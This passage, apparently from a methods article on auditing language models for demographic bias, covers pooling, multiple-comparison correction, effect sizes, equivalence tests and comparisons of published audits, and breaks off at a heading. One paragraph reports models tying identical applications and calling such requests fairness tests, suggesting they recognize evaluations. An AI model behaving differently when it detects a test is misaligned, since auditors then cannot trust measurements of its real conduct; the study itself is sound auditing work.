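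An auditor can instead estimate an average for each group, model and task, and pull each contrast toward the value those averages predict. *DEPART* (2026) uses a related structure to study how language models' accuracy varies across languages. It uses separate variances for languages and for their interactions with models and benchmarks, which helps because many language-benchmark combinations have only one trial.

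Pooling does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. If the assumed distribution is right, 95 percent of the pooled intervals contain the true value on average across contrasts, but the rate can be far lower for a contrast whose true gap is unusual. With the worked example's settings, the interval for a contrast with a true gap of 0.20 points would contain that gap only about 20 percent of the time.

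Pooling can therefore hide the one model that differs from the rest. Suppose the auditor estimates that true gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.02, and one model has an estimated gap of 0.18. This gap is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests, but pooling reduces it to 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. Pooling can also make a fair model look biased when the other models are biased. If the gaps average 0.10 with the same spread, a model with an estimated gap of zero from its own data gets a pooled estimate of 0.08, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.12.

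*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations of language models early, shows how pooling can settle individual cases. When analyzed separately, six of nine experimental conditions supported the conclusion of no effect, and three were undecided. After pooling, all nine supported it. The estimate that moved most was only 0.06 points from zero on a 10-point scale, so the shift mattered little, but pooling would also have pulled a larger outlier toward the other estimates.

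A normal distribution also fits poorly when most gaps are zero and a few are large. In the earlier example with 360 zero gaps and 40 gaps of 0.12 points, suppose half of the 40 favor the reference group and half go against it. Pooling with a normal distribution would detect about 17 of the 40 real gaps with one false positive, much like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but it would estimate the real gaps at only about 0.05 points on average. A distribution with fatter tails would shrink large estimates less.

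With few models, the auditor cannot estimate the spread of the true gaps well. If eight models had true gaps with a standard deviation of 0.05, the simple method of subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps would give a variance estimate of zero or less about 11 percent of the time. Pooling would then give all eight models the same estimate.

Adding tasks where no gap is likely would distort pooling as well as multiple-comparison corrections. It would lower the estimated spread of gaps across tasks, so pooling would shrink the real gaps more.

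### An audit of 108 employers

The closest precedent among audits of human employers used both correction and pooling. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties, and sent up to four pairs of applications per job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

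The companies contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. After Kline and colleagues removed sampling error, the standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 percentage points. The gap between men and women averaged about zero but varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favored men and others favored women.

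To identify companies that discriminated against Black applicants, Kline and colleagues ran a one-sided test for each. They found 31 p-values below .05, when about five would be expected if no company discriminated. They then calculated each company's q-value, the estimated false discovery rate if an auditor flags that company and all those with smaller p-values. The method resembles the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but that procedure allows for every null hypothesis being true, while Kline and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the share of companies that do not discriminate. Such companies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of large p-values limits how many there can be, in this case to 39 percent of companies.

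The study flagged 23 companies at a 5 percent false discovery rate, and about one of them was probably flagged in error. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag about 15 from the published p-values. The number also depends on the test. Two-sided tests flagged 8 companies, and one-sided tests based on shuffling the race labels flagged 35.

Kline and colleagues also pooled the gaps. These are the results for four of the flagged companies, ranked by strength of evidence:

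| Rank | Industry | Estimated gap (points) | Standard error | Pooled gap | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto dealers and services | 9.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 | .0001 |
| 2 | Auto dealers and services | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | .006 |
| 4 | Auto dealers and services | 7.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | .010 |
| 23 | Insurance and real estate | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | .047 |

They estimated the distribution's shape from the data rather than assuming it was normal, and found a long tail of companies with large gaps. This reduced the largest gap from 9.5 to 8.4 points, whereas assuming a normal distribution would have reduced it to about 5.7. The pooled gaps captured lasting differences between companies, since those from the first three rounds of applications had a correlation of about .7 with the underlying gaps in the last two.

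Kline and colleagues used a distribution that excluded gaps favoring Black applicants, so every pooled interval lies above zero by assumption, and the pooled results alone cannot show that a company discriminates. They relied on the q-values to decide which companies to flag. The rankings by q-value and by pooled gap nearly agreed. The 23 flagged companies accounted for about 37 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination, and choosing the 23 companies with the largest pooled gaps would have covered only about 4 percent more.

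In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same researchers graded 97 of the companies. Their method penalized ranking two companies in the wrong order four times as much as it rewarded ranking them correctly. With only two companies to compare, it ranks one below the other only when the probability of being right exceeds 80 percent, and otherwise ties them. The method produced four grades. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22 percent more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps.

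The grades were expected to put about 5 percent of company pairs in the wrong order. But many companies shared a grade, so the correlation between the grades and the true ranking was only .32. Even that correlation required information about each company's industry, which explained about half of the variation in gaps. Without the industry information, there were three grades and the correlation was .21. An auditor of language models could similarly pool models from the same developer, but a model's grade would then depend partly on how the developer's other models behaved.

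The report card's method assumes that the companies' estimates have independent errors. This is plausible for companies that received different applications, but models in an audit usually share names and prompts, so their errors are shared too. Pooling would count a shared error as part of the true mean and pull every model's estimate toward that mean. The auditor should pool within a mixed model that includes names and prompts rather than apply the formula to finished estimates.

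### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, applies these methods to language models. In its model for comparing two language models, results on each benchmark vary around an average for the benchmark's domain, such as coding. The domain averages vary around an average for each language model, and those averages vary around an overall average. The software estimates all the levels together on the log-odds scale.

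They demonstrated the framework on three problems:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all questions would be about 78 percent, because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains.
- GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two of four benchmarks, DS-1000 and BoolQ. Ordinary t-tests led to the same conclusion.
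- Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. They usually passed or failed a given task on every attempt, so Luettgau and colleagues let the probability of success vary more than a standard model allows, and this fitted the data better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

The institute's summary, *HiBayES*, says the framework extends to many models without statistical adjustments. Luettgau and colleagues say this is because it estimates all the parameters simultaneously. But an ordinary regression with fixed effects does too, and its tests still produce false positives at the usual rate. Any protection against false positives comes from pooling the estimates, so it depends on the assumptions about how effects vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*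 (2026) also proposes a random-effects model but still treats testing every pair of models as a multiple-comparisons problem.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, but their three demonstrations do not test this well. The GAIA data had only ten attempts per task and model, but 11,650 in total. None of the demonstrations used simulated data with a known answer, so they cannot show how often the framework would be wrong.

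The prior distributions also matter more when samples are small. In the comparison of two language models, the prior favors a spread between models of around 0.1 or less in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent. Twenty questions are too few to outweigh this assumption, though thousands can. With a spread of 0.1 and an overall average of 50 percent, a model that answered 15 of 20 questions correctly would get a pooled estimate of about 51 percent. An auditor with little data should therefore repeat the analysis with wider priors and report whether the conclusions change.

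### When to shrink, correct or do both

Shrinkage suits questions about size and ranking, such as how large each model's gap is or which model's gap is largest. It works best with many comparable contrasts, because auditors can use them to estimate how much the true gaps vary. An auditor who singles out the largest gap should report its shrunken estimate, whether or not the gap is statistically significant.

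Correcting for multiple comparisons suits yes-or-no decisions that need a known error rate, such as whether to accuse a company of discrimination. It is also safer when the contrasts are few or measure very different things, or when most true gaps are probably close to zero.

A large audit that names models and reports the size of their gaps should use both correction and pooling. The auditor can correct the original p-values to decide which contrasts to flag, then report the pooled estimate of each gap beside the original one. Applying Bonferroni to the pooled estimates would penalize them twice. In the running example with a spread of 0.05, an original gap would then need to be about 5.1 standard errors from zero, or 0.22 points, to count as a finding.

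Sometimes a contrast, like the 0.18-point gap above, passes the correction but shrinks almost to zero after pooling. The model may really differ from the others, or its estimate may have an unusually large error. The auditor should publish the estimates from before and after pooling and retest that model on new names and prompts.

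## Effect sizes and evidence of no difference

After correcting and pooling the estimates, an auditor still has to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. A nonsignificant result is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be fair or the audit may have been too weak to detect a gap.

### Points, ratios and odds

The simplest measure is the difference between groups, in points for a score or percentage points for a yes-or-no decision. For decisions, auditors also report the selection-rate ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) and the odds ratio (the higher odds of selection divided by the lower). The table compares these measures for two studies of human employers and an invented case.

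| Study | Selection rates | Gap | Selection-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% and 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% and 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Invented | 90% and 86.8% | 3.2 points | 0.96 | 1.37 |

A gap of 3.2 points means a third fewer callbacks in the first row but only 4 percent fewer selections in the last. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the invented case, the lower group is 0.96 times as likely to be selected but 1.32 times as likely to be rejected. Auditors should publish both groups' rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

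US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the selection-rate ratio in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is below four fifths, although its 95 percent interval, 0.55 to 0.81, just includes that value.

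The rule's legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission scheduled final action for November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive parts. Employers can still be liable for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a group, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

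The four-fifths rule is a poor pass mark for an audit based on names, whatever its legal future. The rule concerns procedures that apply the same criteria to everyone, whereas these audits test whether a model treats identical applications differently. It is also very lenient when selection is common. If a model selects 50% of the reference group, it can select as few as 40% of another group and still pass.

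### Why odds ratios from a mixed model look larger

Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. The two are close when selection is rare, but if a model selects 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, the odds ratio is 2.67 and the ratio of probabilities is only 1.33.

A logistic mixed model adds a further complication, because its odds ratio describes the effect on a given application and not the effect across all applicants. Suppose half of the applications are strong and half are weak, and that a name from group A halves the odds of an interview on every one of them:

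| Applications | Reference group | Group A | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 2.0 |
| Weak | 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 2.0 |
| All | 50% | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 1.3 |

The gap for all applications is the average of the gaps for strong and weak ones, but the odds ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.3. The comparison is unbiased because both groups have the same applications. *Making apples from oranges* explains that the odds ratio changes in this way even in an ideal randomized trial of any size, whenever a model includes a variable that predicts the outcome. Statisticians call measures with this property noncollapsible. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* reports that differences in probability do not have this problem.

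The more the prompts differ, the further the mixed model's odds ratio is from the odds ratio for the whole population. If the prompts' random intercepts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in log-odds, dividing the mixed model's coefficient by √(1 + 0.35σ²) gives roughly the coefficient for the whole population. With σ = 2, an odds ratio of 2 from the mixed model corresponds to about 1.6 for the whole population. Two audits could therefore report different odds ratios for the same model just because one used more varied applications.

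Either version can be appropriate, depending on the question. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for trials that randomize whole clusters such as hospitals, treats the choice between them as part of defining the estimand. A regulator who wants to know how many people lose interviews needs the population figure, preferably as a gap in percentage points.

### Cohen's d and the spread of responses

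Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, so that researchers can compare results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation usually reflects how much people differ from one another in psychology, but in an audit it may reflect little more than randomness in sampling the model's words.

If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a gap of 0.05 points gives *d* = 0.06, which is negligible by the usual convention. For a more consistent model with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same gap gives *d* = 0.5, even though applicants still lose 0.05 points. An auditor can raise *d* in much the same way for a single model by lowering the temperature.

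Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, when they had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments, 1,000 times each, at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects exceeded a *d* of 4, and the largest reached 21.6. In the project that had repeated these experiments with people, no effect exceeded 2. In most of the experiments, *d* fell as the temperature rose.

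*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a *d* of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 52.5 to 86.6 percent when the prompt included examples. The improvement is large, but *d* is so extreme partly because the model failed in nearly the same way every time without the examples. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave identical ratings throughout some conditions even at a temperature of 1. The standard deviation in those conditions is zero, so a *d* based on it would be undefined.

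### Which standard deviation to divide by

A mixed model contains several standard deviations, and *d* can change more than tenfold depending on which one you divide the effect by. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) show this in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, using an experiment in which 1,020 people recognized 420 words. People responded 16 milliseconds faster after a related prompt. Dividing this effect by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's averages gives *d* = 0.87, and doing the same with each word's averages gives 1.24. Dividing it by the square root of the sum of all the variances in the mixed model gives 0.087.

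Averaging removes noise, so the *d* from averages is larger and depends on the size of the study. When Brysbaert and Stevens used only 20 of the words, the *d* based on people's averages fell from 0.87 to 0.19.

In the running example, a gap of 0.12 points could have any of these values:

| Divide by the spread of | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Residuals, mainly repeats | 0.80 | 0.15 |
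| Gaps on individual prompts | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Averages for individual names | 0.115 | 1.04 |

An auditor who wants a standardized effect should use the spread of all scores, since adding repeats does not systematically change it. That spread still depends on the mix of applications. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge fictional appeals for money, with names signaling race and gender. The average *d* for demographic gaps was between 0.03 and 0.08 for every model, which Lukk describes as low. But the appeals also differed in the cause of the person's need, such as a layoff or heavy drinking, and these differences changed the amounts by hundreds of dollars. If the appeals had been more uniform, the spread would have been smaller and the same gaps would have given a larger *d*.

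Effects measured in dollars are easier to interpret. When models divided $10,000 among four appeals that differed in content as well as race, the gap between White and other claimants averaged $121, about 5 percent of an equal share of $2,500. Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction. Random variation makes that average positive even if every true gap is zero, so part of the $121 may be noise.

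### The smallest effect that matters

The auditor has to decide how large a gap must be to matter, preferably before seeing the results, because statistics cannot determine this. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimeter scale for back pain, researchers treat 9 millimeters as the smallest important difference because that is the change at which patients begin to say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

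In hiring, a natural way to express a score gap is in lost interviews. A gap of 0.05 points could mean that one applicant in twenty scores one point lower. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores 4 or 5, and 40 percent of the lowered scores fall from 4 to 3. The interview rate then falls by 2 percentage points. Someone who applies for 50 jobs screened by the same model would lose one interview on average, and a million applications from the group would lead to 20,000 fewer interviews.

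Any gap above zero adds up to a large total over enough decisions, so the total should not set the threshold by itself. It is more useful to state the loss per applicant, the expected number of decisions and what would happen without the model. A gap of 2 percentage points is about the average racial gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers. A model with that gap might not make hiring worse overall, but it would still treat applicants unfairly.

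Small gaps can also accumulate within a single decision process. If an applicant has to pass five automated stages and each selects group A at 98 percent of the reference group's rate, group A's final rate is about 90 percent of the reference group's. A threshold for a single stage should allow for this.

When a researcher has no practical or theoretical basis for a threshold, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This is a reasonable starting point for basic psychology but suits product audits badly, because a vendor that paid for a smaller audit would get a more lenient threshold.

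### What an audit could have detected

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a study would find with a chosen power, usually 80 percent. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the .05 level. For 80 percent of estimates to pass that point, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which in the running example is

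2.8 × 0.043 = 0.12 points

A Bonferroni correction for 400 contrasts raises it to about 0.20 points. Spreading the same 4,000 responses per group over 80 prompts and 50 names, with one response for each prompt-name pair, would lower the uncorrected figure to 0.09.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports minimum detectable effects alongside the 52 biases it found. The biases ranged in size from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and the smallest came from experiments with larger samples or a less strict correction. The other experiments could have missed biases that small, so their failure to find a bias is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

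A nonsignificant result does not rule out every gap larger than the minimum detectable effect, which describes the design before the data are collected. In the running example, an estimate of 0.08 points would not be significant, but its 95 percent interval would extend to about 0.165. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make a similar point about tests for bias in a model's internal representations. They write that when a test is too weak to find the bias in question, the honest description of a null result is "underpowered", not "unbiased".

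### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often ignore this distinction. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this claim on a nonsignificant test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) criticizes the same inference in claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a margin δ, and asks whether the data contradict this. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, works as follows:

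1. Choose δ, for example 0.10 points.
2. Test whether the true gap is below +δ.
3. Test whether the true gap is above −δ.
4. Conclude that the gap lies within the margin only if both tests are significant at the .05 level.

Suppose the estimate is 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.043. It lies about 1.9 standard errors below +0.10, which gives p = .03, and about 2.8 above −0.10, which gives p = .003. Both one-sided tests are significant, and the auditor reports the larger p-value.

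Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the 90 percent confidence interval, here −0.05 to 0.09, lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test has its own 5 percent error rate, and the true gap cannot be both above +δ and below −δ.

Lakens points out that combining this test with an ordinary one gives four possible outcomes. With a margin of 0.10:

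| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.043 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.09 | No gap detected, and any gap is below the margin |
| 0.06 | 0.043 | −0.02 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.13 | Undetermined |
| 0.16 | 0.043 | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.23 | A gap exists and may exceed the margin |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.08 | A gap exists but is below the margin |

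Reaching the standard error in the last row would require about 160 prompts and 100 names per group. Even with no true gap, the running example's original design would establish equivalence at this margin only about half the time. It would need a margin of about 0.13 points to have 80 percent power.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulators because they place the burden of proof on the firm. A firm benefits from a small audit under an ordinary test, because the audit is unlikely to detect a difference, but a small audit usually fails to clear the product under an equivalence test. Equivalence tests also work for ratios. With a four-fifths tolerance, the auditor tests whether the logarithm of the selection-rate ratio lies within log(1.25) of zero.

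But a firm can still benefit from incorrect standard errors. If an auditor ignored variation between names and prompts in the running example, a model with a true gap of exactly 0.10 points would pass about 25 percent of the time, not 5 percent.

Like the tests, the margin should be chosen before the auditor sees the data, because afterward the auditor can always find a margin that the result satisfies. Some researchers instead report the smallest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does with more than 11,000 paired trials. In the worked example, this would be 0.091 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out but not whether the remaining effects are too small to matter.

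Testing several contrasts affects equivalence tests differently from ordinary tests. To claim that a model has no gap above the margin for any of five groups, an auditor needs all five equivalence tests to succeed, so the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. But requiring all five to succeed lowers power. If each test had 80 percent power and the tests were independent, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

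### An audit that tested its own null results

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran published an audit that combined most of these methods. It tested whether a result from Lukk's study, that the format of the question seemed able to reverse the direction of bias, also held in hiring, lending and medical triage. In Lukk's study, the models rated appeals with Black names 0.090 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale. But when the models ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White claimants and showed no clear difference between Black and White claimants.

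Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which have downloadable weights, and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each domain, they crossed 12 applications with 40 names. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in sets of four. The main analysis used mixed-effects models with random intercepts for applications, names and sets.

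The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 percent, but that does not mean every estimate was close to zero. In lending, models rated Black names 0.045 points higher than White ones, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The interval implies a p-value of about .002, which is above the .0014 threshold for the smallest of 36 p-values.

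The primary test, set in advance, was whether the contrast for Black names in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but the result was undetermined because the interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

The equivalence tests were more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's two estimates, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The table shows the smallest equivalence margin the data support for the difference between Black and White names. The entries for lending and triage follow from the published intervals and standard errors.

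| Format and domain | Smallest margin supported | Margin set beforehand | Conclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.07 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.02 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes, with extra data |
| Ranking, lending | At least 0.08 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, triage | At least 0.14 | 0.067 | No |

The ranking tests in lending and triage had standard errors too large for the tests to succeed, whatever the estimates were. The hiring test also failed at first. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 600 more sets for each model to rank, which reduced the standard error from 0.090 to 0.027 positions. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first estimate, so the sample size was not fixed in advance.

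The conclusive ranking result also relies on a simpler analysis, which clusters errors by set but has no random effect for names. The study dropped the mixed model here because it did not converge on all the data and gave intervals judged unreliable. With ten names per race, the result would no longer be conclusive if the standard deviation between names of the same race exceeded about 0.05 positions. Elsewhere in the study, variation between names was far smaller than that.

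For hiring decisions, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. This interval looks very narrow for 2,400 decisions, which suggests that almost all of the 12 applications got the same answer under every name. If so, few of them can have been close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter.

### Planted disparities and uninformative ties

To check whether their analysis could detect a real gap, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but its interval, from −0.07 to 0.22, included zero, as did the interval for 0.05. The check therefore shows only that the analysis can detect gaps several times larger than the one in dispute. It also tests only the statistics, not whether the models recognized the race that a name was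 meant to signal.

They also reran Lukk's original appeals on the five models. The estimates, 0.193 rating points for Black names and −0.064 positions for Asian ones, were in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero.

A different kind of null result came from sets containing the same application under four names, in which the models tied all four candidates every time. Lukk had seen models split money equally in similar cases and suggested that they recognized a test of bias. But Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models described both kinds as fairness tests 89 percent of the time. Either recognition of a test or the identical content could explain the ties, so a tied ranking is no evidence that a model would treat the groups alike when their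 applications differ. All the ranking estimates therefore come from sets of differing applications.

### The effect of position and a false reversal

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This effect is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that position matters more. Each group appeared equally often in each position, so the position effect did not bias the demographic contrasts. An employer that lists candidates alphabetically would not ensure this balance.

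The side experiment with reworded instructions, described in the first section, also produced a convincing but false reversal. One rewording appeared to turn the small advantage for Black names in hiring into a penalty, because the schedule had accidentally given those names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the experiment with a balanced schedule, the same rewording shifted the contrast by only 0.01 points.

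### Limits of the study

The margins can show whether effects as large as Lukk's estimates carry over to other domains, but not whether smaller effects are harmless. Those estimates are also uncertain. The interval for the 0.067-position penalty ran from 0.017 to 0.116, and a true penalty of 0.03 positions would be compatible with both studies. The penalty was also for Asian names, while the equivalence test in hiring concerned Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in rankings where Lukk had required a strict order, which could explain part of the disagreement.

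Vohra and Ravikiran used names as the only cue and tested 12 applications per domain, which is a small sample. They found that the estimates barely change with random slopes, but this does not show whether the intervals would widen. They sent requests at a temperature of 0, mostly with reasoning turned off, and the equivalence bounds leave out variation between repeated runs. When they turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009, so the results may not apply to employers that leave it on.

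## How published bias audits analyse their results

Vohra and Ravikiran corrected their 36 planned contrasts as one family and tested their null results for equivalence. Other auditors have made different choices, and some of their conclusions would change under another reasonable analysis. Five audits illustrate this, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

### Five audits side by side

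*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early bias audits to use a mixed model. Claude 2.0 answered 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. Each question appeared with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. In a second version, names signaled race and gender.

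Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about 12,000 sentences that were meant to have the same correct label whatever the name. For example, a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification" is not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria. They tested 16 models in three languages with four prompt formats, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

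Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models for advice in nine domains, including employment and health, and gave the user a Chilean name that signaled gender or social class. In their November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Richard Young and Alice Matthews asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide on opioids in up to 56 cases. They ran some models both with and without reasoning, which made 24 configurations. The fifth audit is the later, 11-model version of the hiring study by Gaebler and colleagues.

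The last row of the table lists results that could change under another reasonable analysis.

| | Tamkin and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues | Elbouanani and colleagues | Abeliuk and colleagues | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 70 questions, 1 model | 801 job applications, 20 names per race and gender, 11 models | 2,412 names, 16 models | 118 full names for class, 20 first names for gender, 3 prompts per domain, 3 models | 56 cases, 17 models |
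| Unit of analysis | Completed question, in a mixed model | Response, with errors clustered by application | Average for one name | Single response | Average for one case |
| Treated as random | Questions, and each group's effect on each question | Applications, plus names in a second analysis | Names | Responses | Cases |
| Tests corrected together | None described | None described in the supplement | None described | Word comparisons only | 7 patient groups, and separately all 1,386 comparisons |
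| Effect size | Log-odds | Standard deviations, percentage points | Cohen's *d* | Cohen's *d* | Points on the pain scale, percentage points |
| Could change | Results for names | Race gaps in one model with many missing answers | Smallest differences, claims about model size | Most class differences | Six differences in favor of Black patients |

All five audits use fixed lists of prompts, unlike automated tools such as Petri, in which one language model improvises the probes for another.

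### What counts as one observation

Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the answers for each name and tested the averages. Each country's average summarizes 777,600 answers, but a comparison between groups of countries has at most 228 data points. If they had tested the 1.9 billion single answers, almost any difference would have been statistically significant.

Their comparison of politicians shows how much this matters. Politicians from the left and center scored 0.092 units higher than those from the right and far right, where one unit is the standard deviation between names in a single sentence. If every answer were independent, a gap of 0.0002 would be significant. With one average per politician, the threshold rises to about 0.015, and the observed gap is still well above it. Politicians from the same party may also get similar scores, but even if each of the roughly 230 parties counted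 only once, the gap would be about seven standard errors from zero.

The same method does not support their claim that increasing model size amplifies bias. The average size of the bias was 0.105 in the larger models and 0.076 in the smaller ones, but a test across names can show only that these larger models were more biased than these smaller ones. A claim about size in general needs a test across models, and 14 of the 16 models come from two developers, Meta and Alibaba.

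Tamkin and colleagues treated the 70 questions as a sample of possible decisions. Their mixed model has a random effect for each question and a random slope for each demographic variable across questions. As a check, they calculated the average difference within each question and took the standard error across questions. This gave estimates and margins of error very similar to the mixed model's, as expected when questions are the only random unit. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the language model, so random variation between repeats did not affect the results.

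Young and Matthews' first study shows how the unit of analysis can change a result. Four models each assessed six cases, and one model, Gemma 3 12B, rated pain 0.117 points higher on a ten-point scale for patients with Hispanic women's names than for those with White men's names. The 95 percent interval for this difference ran from 0.05 to 0.20 (uncorrected p = .015) when Young and Matthews treated the 60 pairs of responses as separate observations, and from 0 to 0.28 when they treated the six cases as the observations. In their second study, they added 50 cases written by a clinician and used the case as the unit of analysis throughout.

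Abeliuk and colleagues ran their statistical tests on individual responses. For social class, each model gave 354 responses per domain, one for each combination of 118 full names and three prompts. Three prompts are too few to represent requests for job advice in general, since a model might treat the classes differently on only one of them.

### Names as a source of error

Gaebler and colleagues clustered their errors by application, which does not account for variation between names. *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* reanalyzes the data with random effects for names, and the estimates barely change, so it is unlikely that a few unusual names produced the results. Gaebler and colleagues had selected names from a voter file by how confidently a statistical model could predict the person's race and gender, so the findings apply best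 to names that strongly signal both.

When each group has only two names, a single name can strongly affect the group's result. Young and Matthews used Greg Baker and Todd Walsh as the White men in their six original cases. Gemma rated the other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker could have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than other patients'.

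Abeliuk and colleagues used 59 surnames to signal class but only four first names. In the high-status group, every man is called Agustín and every woman Agustina. In the low-status group, every man is called Byron and every woman Nayareth. Part of the apparent effect of class could therefore come from these four first names.

Tamkin and colleagues described no random effect for names, so their intervals may be too narrow for the questions that used names to signal race and gender. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-White group when the question stated race and gender. The effects were smaller with names, and the effect for Black names was not significant. This may be because those names signalled race weakly, as human raters matched only 58 percent of them to the intended race, compared with all of the White and Asian names.

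### Which tests to correct together

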